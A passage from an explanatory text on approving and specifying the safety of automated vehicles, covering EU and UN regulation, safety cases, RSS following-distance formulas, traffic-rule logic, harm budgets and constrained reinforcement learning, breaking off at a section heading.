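Approval for the whole Union needs the votes of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the population. By September 2026 five countries had accepted the Dutch certificate without tests of their own. Germany's transport minister backed rapid approval in October (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software*). Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 countries behind the system after Italy's endorsement in November. Three more endorsements would not guarantee approval, because national acceptance does not commit a country's vote. Estonia, for example, allowed the system on its roads while leaving its vote open. Fifteen small states would also fall short of the 65 per cent population requirement.

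The committee of member states discussed the matter on 6 October without voting, and the Commission then postponed the next meeting to 15 December, Reuters reported. A vote at that meeting is possible, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), dated 1 December, but not certain. The Commission has confirmed that Tesla must first make safety-related changes to the system, as Jakobi reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* early in the month. On 4 December the Commission was still waiting for those changes.

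## Approval by argument, audit and monitoring

The Dutch authority had to rely largely on audits, track tests and the maker's own safety concept when it approved Tesla's system. Regulators have now made this kind of evidence the main basis for approving cars without a supervising driver. The maker argues in writing that the car is safe enough, and an assessor examines both the argument and the company. Once the car is in service, the maker must monitor it and report what goes wrong.

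### What a safety case contains

A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence, and always applies to a stated use of the system. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the car stops for people on crossings". Evidence is whatever an assessor can inspect, such as test results, crash records or design documents. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports a claim, or why several smaller claims together establish a larger one.

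A checklist contains no argument that a product is safe. It applies the same items to every product, and a product that meets them all passes even if it has a hazard that the people who wrote the list never thought of. The writer of a safety case has to find the product's hazards and then argue that nothing important is missing.

If a proof's premises are true and its steps are valid, its conclusion must be true, whereas the top claim of a safety case can be false even when all the evidence is genuine. For example, two million simulated encounters without a collision are a good reason to expect few collisions in a city only if the simulated traffic resembles the city's, which is a matter of judgement. Safety engineers call a fact that undermines such an inference a defeater.

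Take an invented robotaxi service. The top claim is that the car, with its present software and no driver, can carry passengers on one city's streets with limits up to 50 km/h, at no greater risk to anyone than if people were driving. Three claims support it:

- **Decisions:** when the car knows where the other road users are, it chooses actions that avoid collisions. The evidence is two million simulated encounters, plus track tests that confirm the simulator's braking distances.
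- **Perception:** the car detects other road users early enough to react. The evidence is the error rate on 200,000 labelled images from the city, plus track tests with dummies.
- **Failures:** when a part breaks, or conditions leave the operational design domain, the car brings itself to a safe stop. The evidence is a series of tests in which engineers disconnected sensors and computers one at a time.

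The argument is that an avoidable collision must result from a bad decision, a missed road user or a breakdown, so the three claims leave few ways for the car to do harm. An assessor can question this step too. The Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge hit nothing, but a driver steering around it caused a serious crash. In the failures claim, "safe" must therefore also cover where the car stops.

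Suppose the assessor notices that the company took all its images between April and September. From November, people will cross at dusk in dark coats, and the images contain almost nobody like that. The images are genuine and the error rate is correct, but they don't support the perception claim for the winter months. The top claim is then unsupported too, because the argument needs all three supporting claims. The company can collect winter images and repeat the test. It can also narrow the stated use to full daylight, which is cheaper, provided the car can detect fading light.

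### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body in Geneva, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which do all of the driving. The rules do not cover assistance systems such as Tesla's, which had to use the Article 39 exemption. The forum adopted identical rules under two treaties with different members. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition. More than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted, all in favour, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The United States, Canada and China do not belong to that agreement, but they were among 13 countries that voted to add the rules to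 the 1998 one.

The forum's officials expect Regulation 185 to enter into force in January 2027. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months. Blocking it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote. The technical regulation isn't binding in a country until that country writes it into national law. The law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly will not do so. American law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, and the UN rules are looser.

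That looseness is deliberate. In March the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the safety case, the maker's safety management and in-service monitoring, according to a session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems: Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026). The January draft that Sidley describes sets general requirements for driving, with no numerical performance thresholds. The system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when a collision is unavoidable the system must aim to make it less severe. The maker must show in a safety case that the system is free from "unreasonable risk", that its hazards have been identified and reduced, and that its behaviour has been validated for the intended roads and conditions.

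The *safety management system* consists of the company's own arrangements for safety, which cover who may approve a release, how an engineer reports a hazard, and what happens after a crash. It has to apply from the car's development through the years after sale, and internal and external auditors examine it periodically. An audit can reveal that a company ignores its own procedures, but it can't establish that the trained network is safe, even when the procedures are excellent.

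The rules also cover simulators, since much of the evidence will come from them. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, reports that test environments, including virtual ones, must meet strict credibility criteria. If a simulator's brakes worked as well on wet asphalt as on dry, a car that cannot stop in the rain could pass every test in it. The maker therefore has to know what its simulator represents well and what it does not, and the authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests. Comparing simulated braking with real braking on a wet track would reveal the error, but checking whether simulated pedestrians behave like real ones is much harder.

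After approval, the maker must report critical occurrences promptly and broader trends periodically, and the car must record safety-related data. Crashes are too rare to give quick warnings, so officials are also looking at more frequent events. In October, the European Commission presented research on such indicators, based on American recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the distance to the vehicle in front distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. This measure is useful for warning of following too closely, but it would not have helped with the pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi.

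### What the rules require of learned systems

The January draft does not require any particular technology. A maker may use trained networks, hand-written rules or formal proofs, and must justify the choice through the safety case. The forum also plans a guidance document to help makers and authorities interpret the rules, with a vote possible in March 2027. The subjects GlobalAutoRegs lists for the document include safety cases, test environments and monitoring, but none is specific to machine learning, formal proof or training methods.

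Governments have put learned systems on the agenda for a second phase of work, which starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and must produce proposals by January 2029. Japan proposed in October that the group first identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss whether such systems need requirements of their own, and only then amend the rules. Japan is concerned about the familiar problems of opaque decisions and unrepeatable tests, and also that investigators may be unable to find the cause of an accident. But the group's mandate requires any new provisions to be technology-neutral, which will make it difficult to write rules for only one kind of software.

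To get round this, the Netherlands has suggested an audited "AI management system" that would cover a maker's data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. Authorities would not need special test procedures for AI, and model updates would not each need a new approval. This would be convenient for companies that retrain often. Like ISO 26262, however, it would rely on a rigorous process, an approach that is weakest for trained networks.

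### Europe's and China's own rules

The European Union has had rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that drive within a predefined area or along a fixed route, as well as cars that park themselves. It defines "unreasonable risk" as a higher level of risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations.

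The maker sets the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. It must then show that the system will not increase risk, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. The requirement for each scenario matters because averages can hide a weakness. A car that hardly ever hits other cars could have a better overall record than human drivers and still injure more children stepping out from between parked vehicles. But dividing the evidence by scenario leaves less for each one. If 275 million miles without a death are barely enough for one overall comparison, makers will not settle dozens of separate comparisons by driving before approval, and will have to fill the gap with simulation and argument.

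The authority reads the documents, tests the car on a track and in traffic, and simulates faults to see how the car reacts. It examines the maker's argument through "spot checks" to establish that the reasoning is understandable and logical and that the car's functions put it into practice. Simulation may supplement the prescribed physical tests but may not replace them. The certificate for the safety management system lasts three years at most. The regulation calls for the maker to document the data processing if the system uses "continuous learning algorithms", which go on changing in use. The suggested methods for hazard analysis are established ones such as fault trees, or any similar process. A maker could put a formal proof into the file, but the list of suggested methods doesn't particularly encourage it.

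Until recently, makers could register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type per year in the Union under this scheme. In *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the European Commission said it would lift the limit for automated valet parking first, and added detailed requirements for it that are much stricter than the general rules. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and it must avoid *all* collisions with people or objects that cross or stand in its path ahead. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria. With the same delay and braking as in the earlier example, a car at 30 km/h needs about 6 metres to stop, and the maker must set a lower maximum speed where the garage is too narrow for that. A rule without exceptions is feasible here because the car is slow and the surroundings are simple.

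In August 2026 China announced a mandatory national standard that takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it covers Level 3 systems, in which a person must take over on request, and Level 4 systems, which do not need anyone to take over within their operational design domain. It excludes automated parking. Makers must maintain safety assurance throughout the product's life and test in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. Vehicles with Level 3 systems must monitor whether the driver is ready to take over. GlobalAutoRegs records that China's representative at the UN said in January that the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions. Chinese and European makers will therefore need much the same evidence, but the Chinese state appears to have fixed more of the detail in advance.

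### An experiment on the road

Eriksson, of Lund University, criticises the European approach in *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026). He starts from three sources of opacity in algorithms described by the sociologist Jenna Burrell: companies keep them secret, most people lack the training to read them, and learned models are too complex even for experts to follow. He adds a fourth source, which is that some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment, so laboratory tests cannot reveal all of it beforehand.

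He finds that the EU regulation deals with this in three ways. It restricts where and when the vehicle may drive, tests the whole system's behaviour in scenarios without examining how its components work, and relies on road tests and surveillance after sale. He argues that this last approach removes the boundary between testing and deployment, because the authority approves the vehicle without resolving the uncertainty and keeps adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, with the public as subjects in an expanding laboratory.

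Supporters of the UN rules describe the same situation more approvingly. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, and expects the "true test" to come from operational experience. Eriksson's description is also supported by the rarity of fatal crashes, which prevents any authority from measuring a new system's death rate before approval.

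Whether this is objectionable depends on how much uncertainty is left and who bears it. Capping the number of cars limits the possible harm but slows the learning. If 1,500 robotaxis each drove 50,000 miles a year, they would need nearly four years to cover 275 million miles. Unlike passengers, pedestrians do not choose to take part in this experiment. The same is true when a newly licensed teenager takes to the road, but a flaw in a robotaxi's software can recur in every car that runs it.

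### Waymo's safety case

American law did not require Waymo to write a safety case, but the company has one. Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, in *Building a credible case for safety*, define a safety case as a formal explanation, with supporting evidence, of how a company determines that its vehicle is safe enough to drive on public roads without a human driver. They also expect the company to explain why its criteria are sufficient and why its way of evaluating them is credible, as well as listing the criteria and results. In the invented robotaxi example, the company would have to defend its choice of 200,000 images as a test of perception before reporting the error rate on them.

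Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes how the company decides on a release. It has twelve acceptance criteria, which it applies before safety-relevant software updates, expansions into new areas and the introduction of new vehicle platforms. Together they are meant to establish four things:

- the system meets its stated requirements;
- it performs well for the intended service and location;
- the company has reduced the known risks;
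- monitoring is in place to catch new ones.

Waymo uses both numerical criteria and qualitative judgement because it holds that no single metric is enough. A steering committee and a safety board review whether the remaining risk stays within targets the company set beforehand. The safety case documents this whole procedure and tests whether it works, and the crash record shows whether the predictions were correct.

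This is a sensible way to deal with new software versions, which cannot build up a long record before release. The low rate of injury crashes suggests that the predictions have mostly been good, though the recall over school buses was an exception. But the people who decide on a release work within Waymo's own governance structure, and outsiders can check the crash record only after the cars have been on the road. Waymo acknowledges that the industry has no consensus on how to build the case for a deployment, so even an expert outsider would have no agreed standard for judging it.

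### Who checks the argument

In all these schemes the maker writes the safety case and selects most of the evidence. Because the maker needs the approval, it is poorly placed to look for reasons against it. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, warned the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" unless the agency or independent experts verify them. The risk is greatest in the United States, where no authority has to approve a car before sale. European authorities can demand tests and inspect the maker's analysis, which is a safeguard, but an authority that makes spot checks still depends on the maker to have looked hard for defeaters. The best argument for letting the maker write the case is that nobody else knows the system well enough to do it, which is also a reason to have independent reviewers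 with full access.

Under the EU regulation, the maker keeps its confidential analysis on its own premises but lets the authority inspect it. Trade secrets can justify this, but researchers and the public cannot see the analysis, so they have to trust the authority's competence, as they did with the Tesla approval. Consumer Reports asks for less than full disclosure. It wants companies to report the miles driven with the system engaged, so that others can calculate crash rates, and to state whether remote staff were assisting. Neither disclosure would reveal much about the software.

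The vagueness of "unreasonable risk" is harder to defend. The EU compares the car with manually driven vehicles, whose crash statistics include drunk and tired drivers. The UN rules use a stricter standard, a competent and careful human driver, but nobody keeps separate crash statistics for such drivers. Consumer Reports wants objective criteria for the comparison. It also reports that 68 per cent of American adults in a 2024 survey wanted stricter safety standards for autonomous vehicles than for ordinary ones, so matching human drivers might not satisfy the public. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, draft guidance to the UN rules has each maker explain how it determines and applies the concept of a competent and careful driver, so two makers could give different answers and both win approval.

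Even the list of what the car must not hit is unsettled. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed in May that "other road user" should include animals. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the question.

Regulators can reasonably defend broad terms because a fixed number would soon be out of date, and nobody could measure a death rate before approval. Broad terms also let a maker choose the kind of evidence that suits its system. A maker could offer a mathematical proof, but it would have to state which claim in the safety case the proof supports.

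In the robotaxi example, a proof could hardly establish the top claim, which compares the car with human drivers in a real city. It also couldn't establish the perception claim, since nobody can completely define a pedestrian. A few legal requirements are already exact enough to prove. Under the EU regulation, a vehicle with standing passengers must normally keep its horizontal acceleration below 2.4 m/s², which engineers could guarantee by limiting every command to the brakes, motor and steering. Among the claims that matter for collisions, the decisions claim is the most promising candidate for proof. A proof could replace two million simulated encounters with a statement about every encounter that fits its assumptions. But "chooses actions that avoid collisions" is still too imprecise to prove, since a car can be standing still when someone else drives into it. The claim would have to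 specify which collisions the car must avoid and what it may assume about everyone else.

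## Stating in formulas what safe driving is

To prove that a car's decisions are safe, somebody first has to replace "avoids collisions" with an exact condition that a computer can check from the positions and speeds of everyone on the road. This condition is called the specification. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) treat being able to verify whether a state or an action is safe as a precondition for any formal claim about the system.

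No car can guarantee that it will never collide with anything. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the example of a car in the middle lane of a motorway with other vehicles on every side. If they all steer towards it, it cannot avoid a crash, and it can avoid such positions only by staying parked. Engineers therefore use weaker requirements. They can prescribe how the car must behave towards others, keep it out of every place that others could lawfully reach, or limit how often people may get hurt.

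### A rule of conduct

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors work at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance technology to carmakers. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), puts into mathematics the legal duty to take reasonable care not to harm others. It rests on five common-sense rules:

- do not run into the car in front;
- do not cut in recklessly;
- treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take;
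- be careful where you cannot see far;
- avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *w*² / (2*c*).

Here *v* is the speed of the rear car and *w* that of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond and, in the worst case, accelerates at rate *a* during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most *c*. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds. The third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. If the result is negative, *d* is zero.

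Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *c* = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 36.75 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres. The rear car must therefore stay at least 22 metres behind, a gap of 1.1 seconds. Comparing the two stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently than the front car, so the gap is smallest either at the start or once both have stopped.

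This covers a single emergency. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to a whole journey by induction. While the gap is larger than *d*, the car may drive without restriction. When the gap shrinks to *d*, the car has ρ seconds to respond, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. By the definition of *d*, it cannot hit the car in front during that time, and the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to *d*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result for the direction of travel using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously. In heavy traffic, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest one.

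The guarantee depends on the parameters. On a wet road the rear car can no longer count on braking at 6 m/s², and if *b* falls to 4 m/s², *d* rises from 22 to 40 metres. If the front car's hardest braking falls in the same proportion, to 5.3 m/s², *d* is only 28 metres, but the front car may have better tyres or be on a drier patch, so 40 is the cautious figure. The most cautious choice would be to assume the front car could stop instantly. That requires 47 metres even on a dry road, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject it because traffic could not flow normally. But a car that hits a stationary lorry does stop almost instantly, and the guarantee does not cover a car following 22 metres behind it.

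Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values that give the rear car a response time of 0.3 seconds and only comfortable braking, at 4 m/s². With these values, the same two cars need 34 metres between them on a dry road. Physics does not determine which figure is right, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters. In 2022 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published a standard, IEEE 2846, that lists what a safety model must assume about the foreseeable behaviour of other road users, such as how hard they may brake, but does not set the values.

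The formula also needs correct measurements. If the sensors report that the car in front is travelling at 20 m/s when its actual speed is 18 m/s, the car behind calculates a required distance of 22 metres instead of 27.

RSS also has definitions for oncoming traffic, lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and car parks. Hasuo points out that there are a huge number of types of situation, and each needs its own rule and proof. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because proofs remain valid and the collection of proved rules can only grow.

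### Lawful positions and traffic rules

A second approach starts from what other road users might do. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek et al., 2020) defines *legal safety* as the car never causing an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. A collision that someone else causes by breaking the rules does not violate it.

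Pek, Koschi and Althoff, in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, explain how to check this while driving. For each road user the sensors detect, the computer calculates all the places that person or vehicle could occupy at each future moment, allowing for measurement errors. It does the same for the car itself along its planned path, allowing for small deviations. The plan passes if, at every moment *t* until it ends,

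*O*_car(*t*) ∩ *O*_others(*t*) = ∅,

which means that the two regions never overlap. The plan must also end with the car in a safe state, such as at a standstill in a suitable place.

These regions grow quickly. A vehicle doing 20 m/s that can brake or accelerate at 8 m/s² will be somewhere within an 8-metre stretch of road after one second, and within a 32-metre stretch after two. To keep the regions manageable, Pek, Koschi and Althoff assume that nobody reverses along a lane, accelerates beyond a set speed or changes into a lane meant for the opposite direction. If a driver breaks one of these assumptions, the computer drops that assumption for that driver. Once a car has strayed into an oncoming lane, for example, its region also includes the places it could reach there, though the limit on its acceleration still applies.

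Such assumptions simplify the law considerably. To state traffic rules more fully, researchers use temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated German rules for dual carriageways into formulas of the type

always (premise → conclusion).

Esterle and colleagues wrote the law's exceptions into the premises of their formulas. German drivers, for example, may not pass on the right unless they are in an acceleration lane, in a lane that branches off, in dense traffic, or on certain roads in towns. The formula bans passing on the right when none of these conditions holds. The law does not define dense traffic, so the researchers chose a threshold of eight vehicles within 20 metres. The law also requires drivers to overtake at a "substantially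 higher" speed. Courts have interpreted this as a difference of 10 km/h for lorries, and the researchers used the same figure for cars.

The plain version of temporal logic that they used cannot express deadlines. *TR2MTL* (2024) recommends metric or signal temporal logic for rules that involve durations. In signal temporal logic, with G for "always" and F for "eventually", an engineer could write

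G (another car cuts in → F[0, 3 s] (gap ≥ *d*)).

Whenever another car cuts in, the gap must return to the safe distance *d* within three seconds. The RSS formula can supply *d*, so a rule of conduct and a traffic rule can belong to the same specification. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), many planning systems already check intended paths against such formulas, for example on speed limits, and reject any path that breaks one.

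### A budget for harm

In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), from a Swedish research institute and companies including Volvo, specify the results a car must achieve and leave open how it should drive. They propose this as a replacement for the hazard analysis in ISO 26262. For a car that makes its own decisions, the list of dangerous situations is practically endless. The exposure ratings in that analysis also depend on the car's decisions, since a car that slows down early will seldom need to brake hard.

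Their alternative is a budget. Society, or whoever decides on its behalf, sets a maximum rate for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, moderate injuries and deaths. Engineers divide all possible incidents into types and estimate how much each type adds to each class. For every class *j*, the total must stay below the limit:

*f*(*j*,1) + *f*(*j*,2) + … + *f*(*j*,*n*) < *F*(*j*),

where *f*(*j*,*k*) is the rate at which incidents of type *k* lead to consequence *j*. In one of their invented examples, 70 per cent of collisions with a pedestrian or cyclist at under 10 km/h cause light injuries and 30 per cent moderate ones. Suppose the limit is 5 moderate injuries per 100 million kilometres, and that half of all faster collisions cause one. Ten slow collisions and two faster ones over that distance would lead to 3 + 1 = 4 moderate injuries, which is within the budget. With five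 faster collisions the total would be 5.5, and the engineers would have to make one type or the other rarer.

If the types cover every conceivable incident, so does the specification. It includes near misses, such as passing within a metre of a pedestrian at more than 10 km/h, and crashes that the car provokes between other vehicles. The Waymo that stopped in a freeway lane near the Golden Gate Bridge would count under this scheme, though nothing touched it. Its stop would also break the German rule against stopping on motorways, but not the RSS following-distance rule, which applies to the driver behind.

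Warg and colleagues concede that their proposal may seem controversial, since it amounts to stating how many people a fleet may kill and injure per hour of operation. They reply that existing standards also tolerate some harm, but leave it implicit in their risk classes. They propose no actual limits, and they recognize that harm can be unfairly distributed even when the total is low. Hardly anyone would accept a low death rate, for example, if all the dead were children, whom the car was worse at avoiding than adults.

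### A child behind a van

Suppose a car is about to pass a parked van with one metre to spare, and a child may step out from in front of the van at any moment. Let τ be the time the child needs to cover that metre. The car is safe if its stopping distance is no longer than the distance it would otherwise cover in τ. If the child appears when the car is further away than that, the car can stop. If the child appears later, the front of the car will be past before the child gets there (ignoring the rest of the car). With speed *v*, delay ρ and braking *b*, the condition is

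*v*ρ + *v*² / (2*b*) ≤ *v*τ, so *v* ≤ 2*b*(τ − ρ).

With a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 m/s², the car may pass at up to 27 km/h if the child walks at 1.5 m/s, but at less than 8 km/h if the child runs at 3 m/s. Gentler braking lowers both limits. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) uses 4 m/s² as a compromise between keeping emergency stops comfortable and avoiding overcautious driving. At that rate, the car may pass at no more than 13 km/h even if the child walks.

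Under RSS, the car must allow for hidden people moving at up to a speed that counts as reasonable. If regulators set that at walking pace, a car doing 27 km/h has behaved properly even when it hits a child who ran. Legal safety gives a similar result if the traffic rules forbid running out in front of a car. One optimistic assumption can make a guarantee almost worthless. In their evaluation, Pek, Koschi and Althoff limited the acceleration of pedestrians whom the sensors had already detected to 0.6 m/s². They did not apply this limit to hidden people, but if it were applied, someone starting from a standstill would need 1.8 seconds to cover the metre, and the formula would let the car pass at over 90 km/h.

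In a harm budget, the child's injury counts in full however fast the child was running, but the budget doesn't specify a speed for passing this van. Warg and colleagues would let the car use local information, because the chance of somebody running into the road varies with time and place. The car could then pass the van outside a school slowly when lessons end and faster at midnight, much as careful drivers do. But the engineers would have knowingly accepted the risk that a child runs out at midnight.

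### A merge that others must allow

A car on a slip road has to join dense traffic before its lane ends. Under RSS it may make others slow down, but it must leave the driver behind enough room to respond. At 20 m/s, with the earlier parameters, it needs 22 metres in front and 22 behind, plus its own length. If the driver behind is a human who takes one second to respond, the distance behind rises to 36 metres. In rush-hour traffic there may be no such gap until somebody opens one, and the car can signal and wait but cannot count on that happening.

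Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues decided against requiring a gap so large that nobody else has to slow down, because the car would then hold up traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as a rule that permits assertive driving but forbids aggressive driving, and notes that the boundary between the two depends on what a society accepts. The same parameters may therefore not suit both Munich and Naples.

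Traffic law gives only limited help in defining safe driving. Where a lane ends, German law requires drivers in the next lane to let others in alternately, which is known as the zip rule. On motorways it also gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way. Esterle and colleagues found that the law does not make either rule an exception to the other. A driver whom nobody lets in may not force the merge, and courts often divide the blame after a crash. It is therefore unclear whether legal safety allows a car to start a merge that depends on others making room. If lawful drivers always make room, the car may start the merge. But in the recordings that Esterle and colleagues analysed, about 1 per cent of vehicles at a German merge and more than 2 per cent at a Chinese one broke the zip rule, so such a car would soon meet a driver who closes the gap. If drivers may lawfully refuse to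 make room, the car has to be ready to stop at the end of the lane.

Warg and colleagues would count careless driving as an incident when it forces someone else into an emergency manoeuvre. A car could then merge assertively as long as this rarely happened. This standard is probably closest to how people judge each other's merging, but the car would need to predict reliably how the driver behind will react.

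### Crossing a solid line to pass a wreck

If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, a car that must always stay in its lane will wait until someone tows the vehicle away. Engineers could write exceptions for broken-down vehicles, fallen trees and delivery vans, but they could never list every case.

In *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) rank the rules instead. In their example, avoiding collisions comes first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. Each possible path gets a score for how badly it violates each rule. Driving round the wreck and returning to the lane scores (0, 1, 1), and waiting in the lane scores (0, 5, 0). The planner compares the first numbers, then the second if the first are equal, and so on, as in a dictionary. Both paths avoid a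 collision and the first makes more progress, so the car drives round. If staying in the lane ranked above progress, the car would wait.

A strict ranking of rules can produce silly decisions, because the smallest difference in how far a higher rule is violated outweighs any difference on a lower one. Halder and colleagues therefore sort violations into broad classes, so that exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or by 1 km/h can count the same. They also argue that any deliberate violation should need approval from a control instance, such as a remote safety operator or an automatic verification system. Without approval, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

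Neither RSS nor a harm budget has a rule against crossing the solid line. Under RSS, the car may use the opposite lane if it and any oncoming car could both stop in time. Under a harm budget, it may do so if this seldom leads to harm. Most people would want the car to pass the wreck, but a maker that relies on either specification alone would still have to explain to the police why its cars cross solid lines.

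### Blameless and harmless

RSS and legal safety both aim for a car that is never to blame, whereas a harm budget limits injuries regardless of who is at fault. The difference matters when someone else makes a mistake. If a driver looking at a phone hits a robotaxi from behind, the passenger may have a broken neck even though the robotaxi complied with both RSS and legal safety.

One argument for blamelessness as a standard is that a car cannot control what other road users do. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) argues that trying to avoid every situation in which others could cause a crash is neither possible nor sensible. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) adds that a planner that assumes the worst of everyone in dense traffic will expect a collision every few seconds. Blamelessness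 also sets a clear limit on makers' liability, and Hasuo considers liability one of the main obstacles to large-scale deployment. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there would be no collisions if all road users followed RSS.

But real drivers don't always keep to such rules. When Esterle and colleagues applied their formulas to the recorded traffic, drivers were closer than the safe distance about 8 per cent of the time at the German site and about 4 per cent at the Chinese site. About a quarter of lane changes left too little room for the vehicle behind. A guarantee that assumes lawful behaviour therefore regularly fails to hold in ordinary traffic, though most of these violations don't lead to a crash.

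A specification based on blame can also reward bad driving. Under the RSS following rule, the front car may brake at up to *c* at any time. A robotaxi that brakes hard for every plastic bag would comply, and the drivers who hit it from behind would be blamed. This matters in practice, because in most of the Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, another vehicle had run into the back of the Waymo. Those crashes do not show that the Waymos braked needlessly, but a specification based on blame gives a maker no reason to find out whether they did. Warg and colleagues object more generally that RSS ignores how often incidents happen and how severe they are. RSS can also blame good driving. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) points out that it can assign responsibility to a driver who helped others by departing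 from the prescribed response, for instance by closing up on the car in front to let an ambulance through.

The fifth rule of RSS narrows the difference considerably, because it requires a car to avoid a crash that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another. However, the car may assume that the other driver will carry on as before when it plans its escape, and it has no duty to act if it finds no permitted manoeuvre. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a test that depends less on fault. It replays a collision with a reference braking policy controlling the tested car along the same path. If the reference policy avoids the collision, the tested car could have avoided it too. The test gives only a lower limit on the number of avoidable collisions, because swerving might have prevented some that braking could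 not.

The critics have the better argument about the vehicle as a whole. Under the European comparison with manually driven vehicles, a car whose passengers get hurt more often than those of human drivers should fail, even if the car is never to blame. Never being to blame is a more practical standard for a single decision, because nobody can promise more than that in traffic. Warg and colleagues accept that a model like RSS may be part of the solution if the resulting incident rates stay within the budget. Engineers could, for example, measure how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² and raise *c* until the remaining crashes are rare enough.

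The two kinds of specification also call for different techniques. A shield can compare the gap with 22 metres before every action. A budget can only constrain a policy's average performance over many journeys, because a single action has no injury rate.

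## Limits on expected harm during training

The most common form of safe reinforcement learning builds a limit on harm into the training of a policy. It counts harm separately from the reward for driving well, and looks for the policy with the highest reward among those whose average harm stays within the limit. The safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts with this method and covers shields later.

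### The constrained problem

The usual mathematical description is the constrained Markov decision process, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book is the standard reference. It adds a cost for each step and a limit *d* to the ordinary process. In the simplest case the cost is 1 when the car crashes and 0 otherwise. If *V*(π) is the expected total reward under a policy π, and *J*(π) is the expected total cost, the task is to

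maximise *V*(π) subject to *J*(π) ≤ *d*.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this definition. There can also be several costs, each with its own limit.

Both totals are normally discounted, which suits rewards better than crashes. With ten decisions a second and γ = 0.99, a crash one minute into a trip counts only 0.24 per cent as much as one at the start, so a limit on discounted cost is not a limit on crashes per trip. Without discounting, *J* is the expected number of crashes per trip.

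### Penalties set by hand

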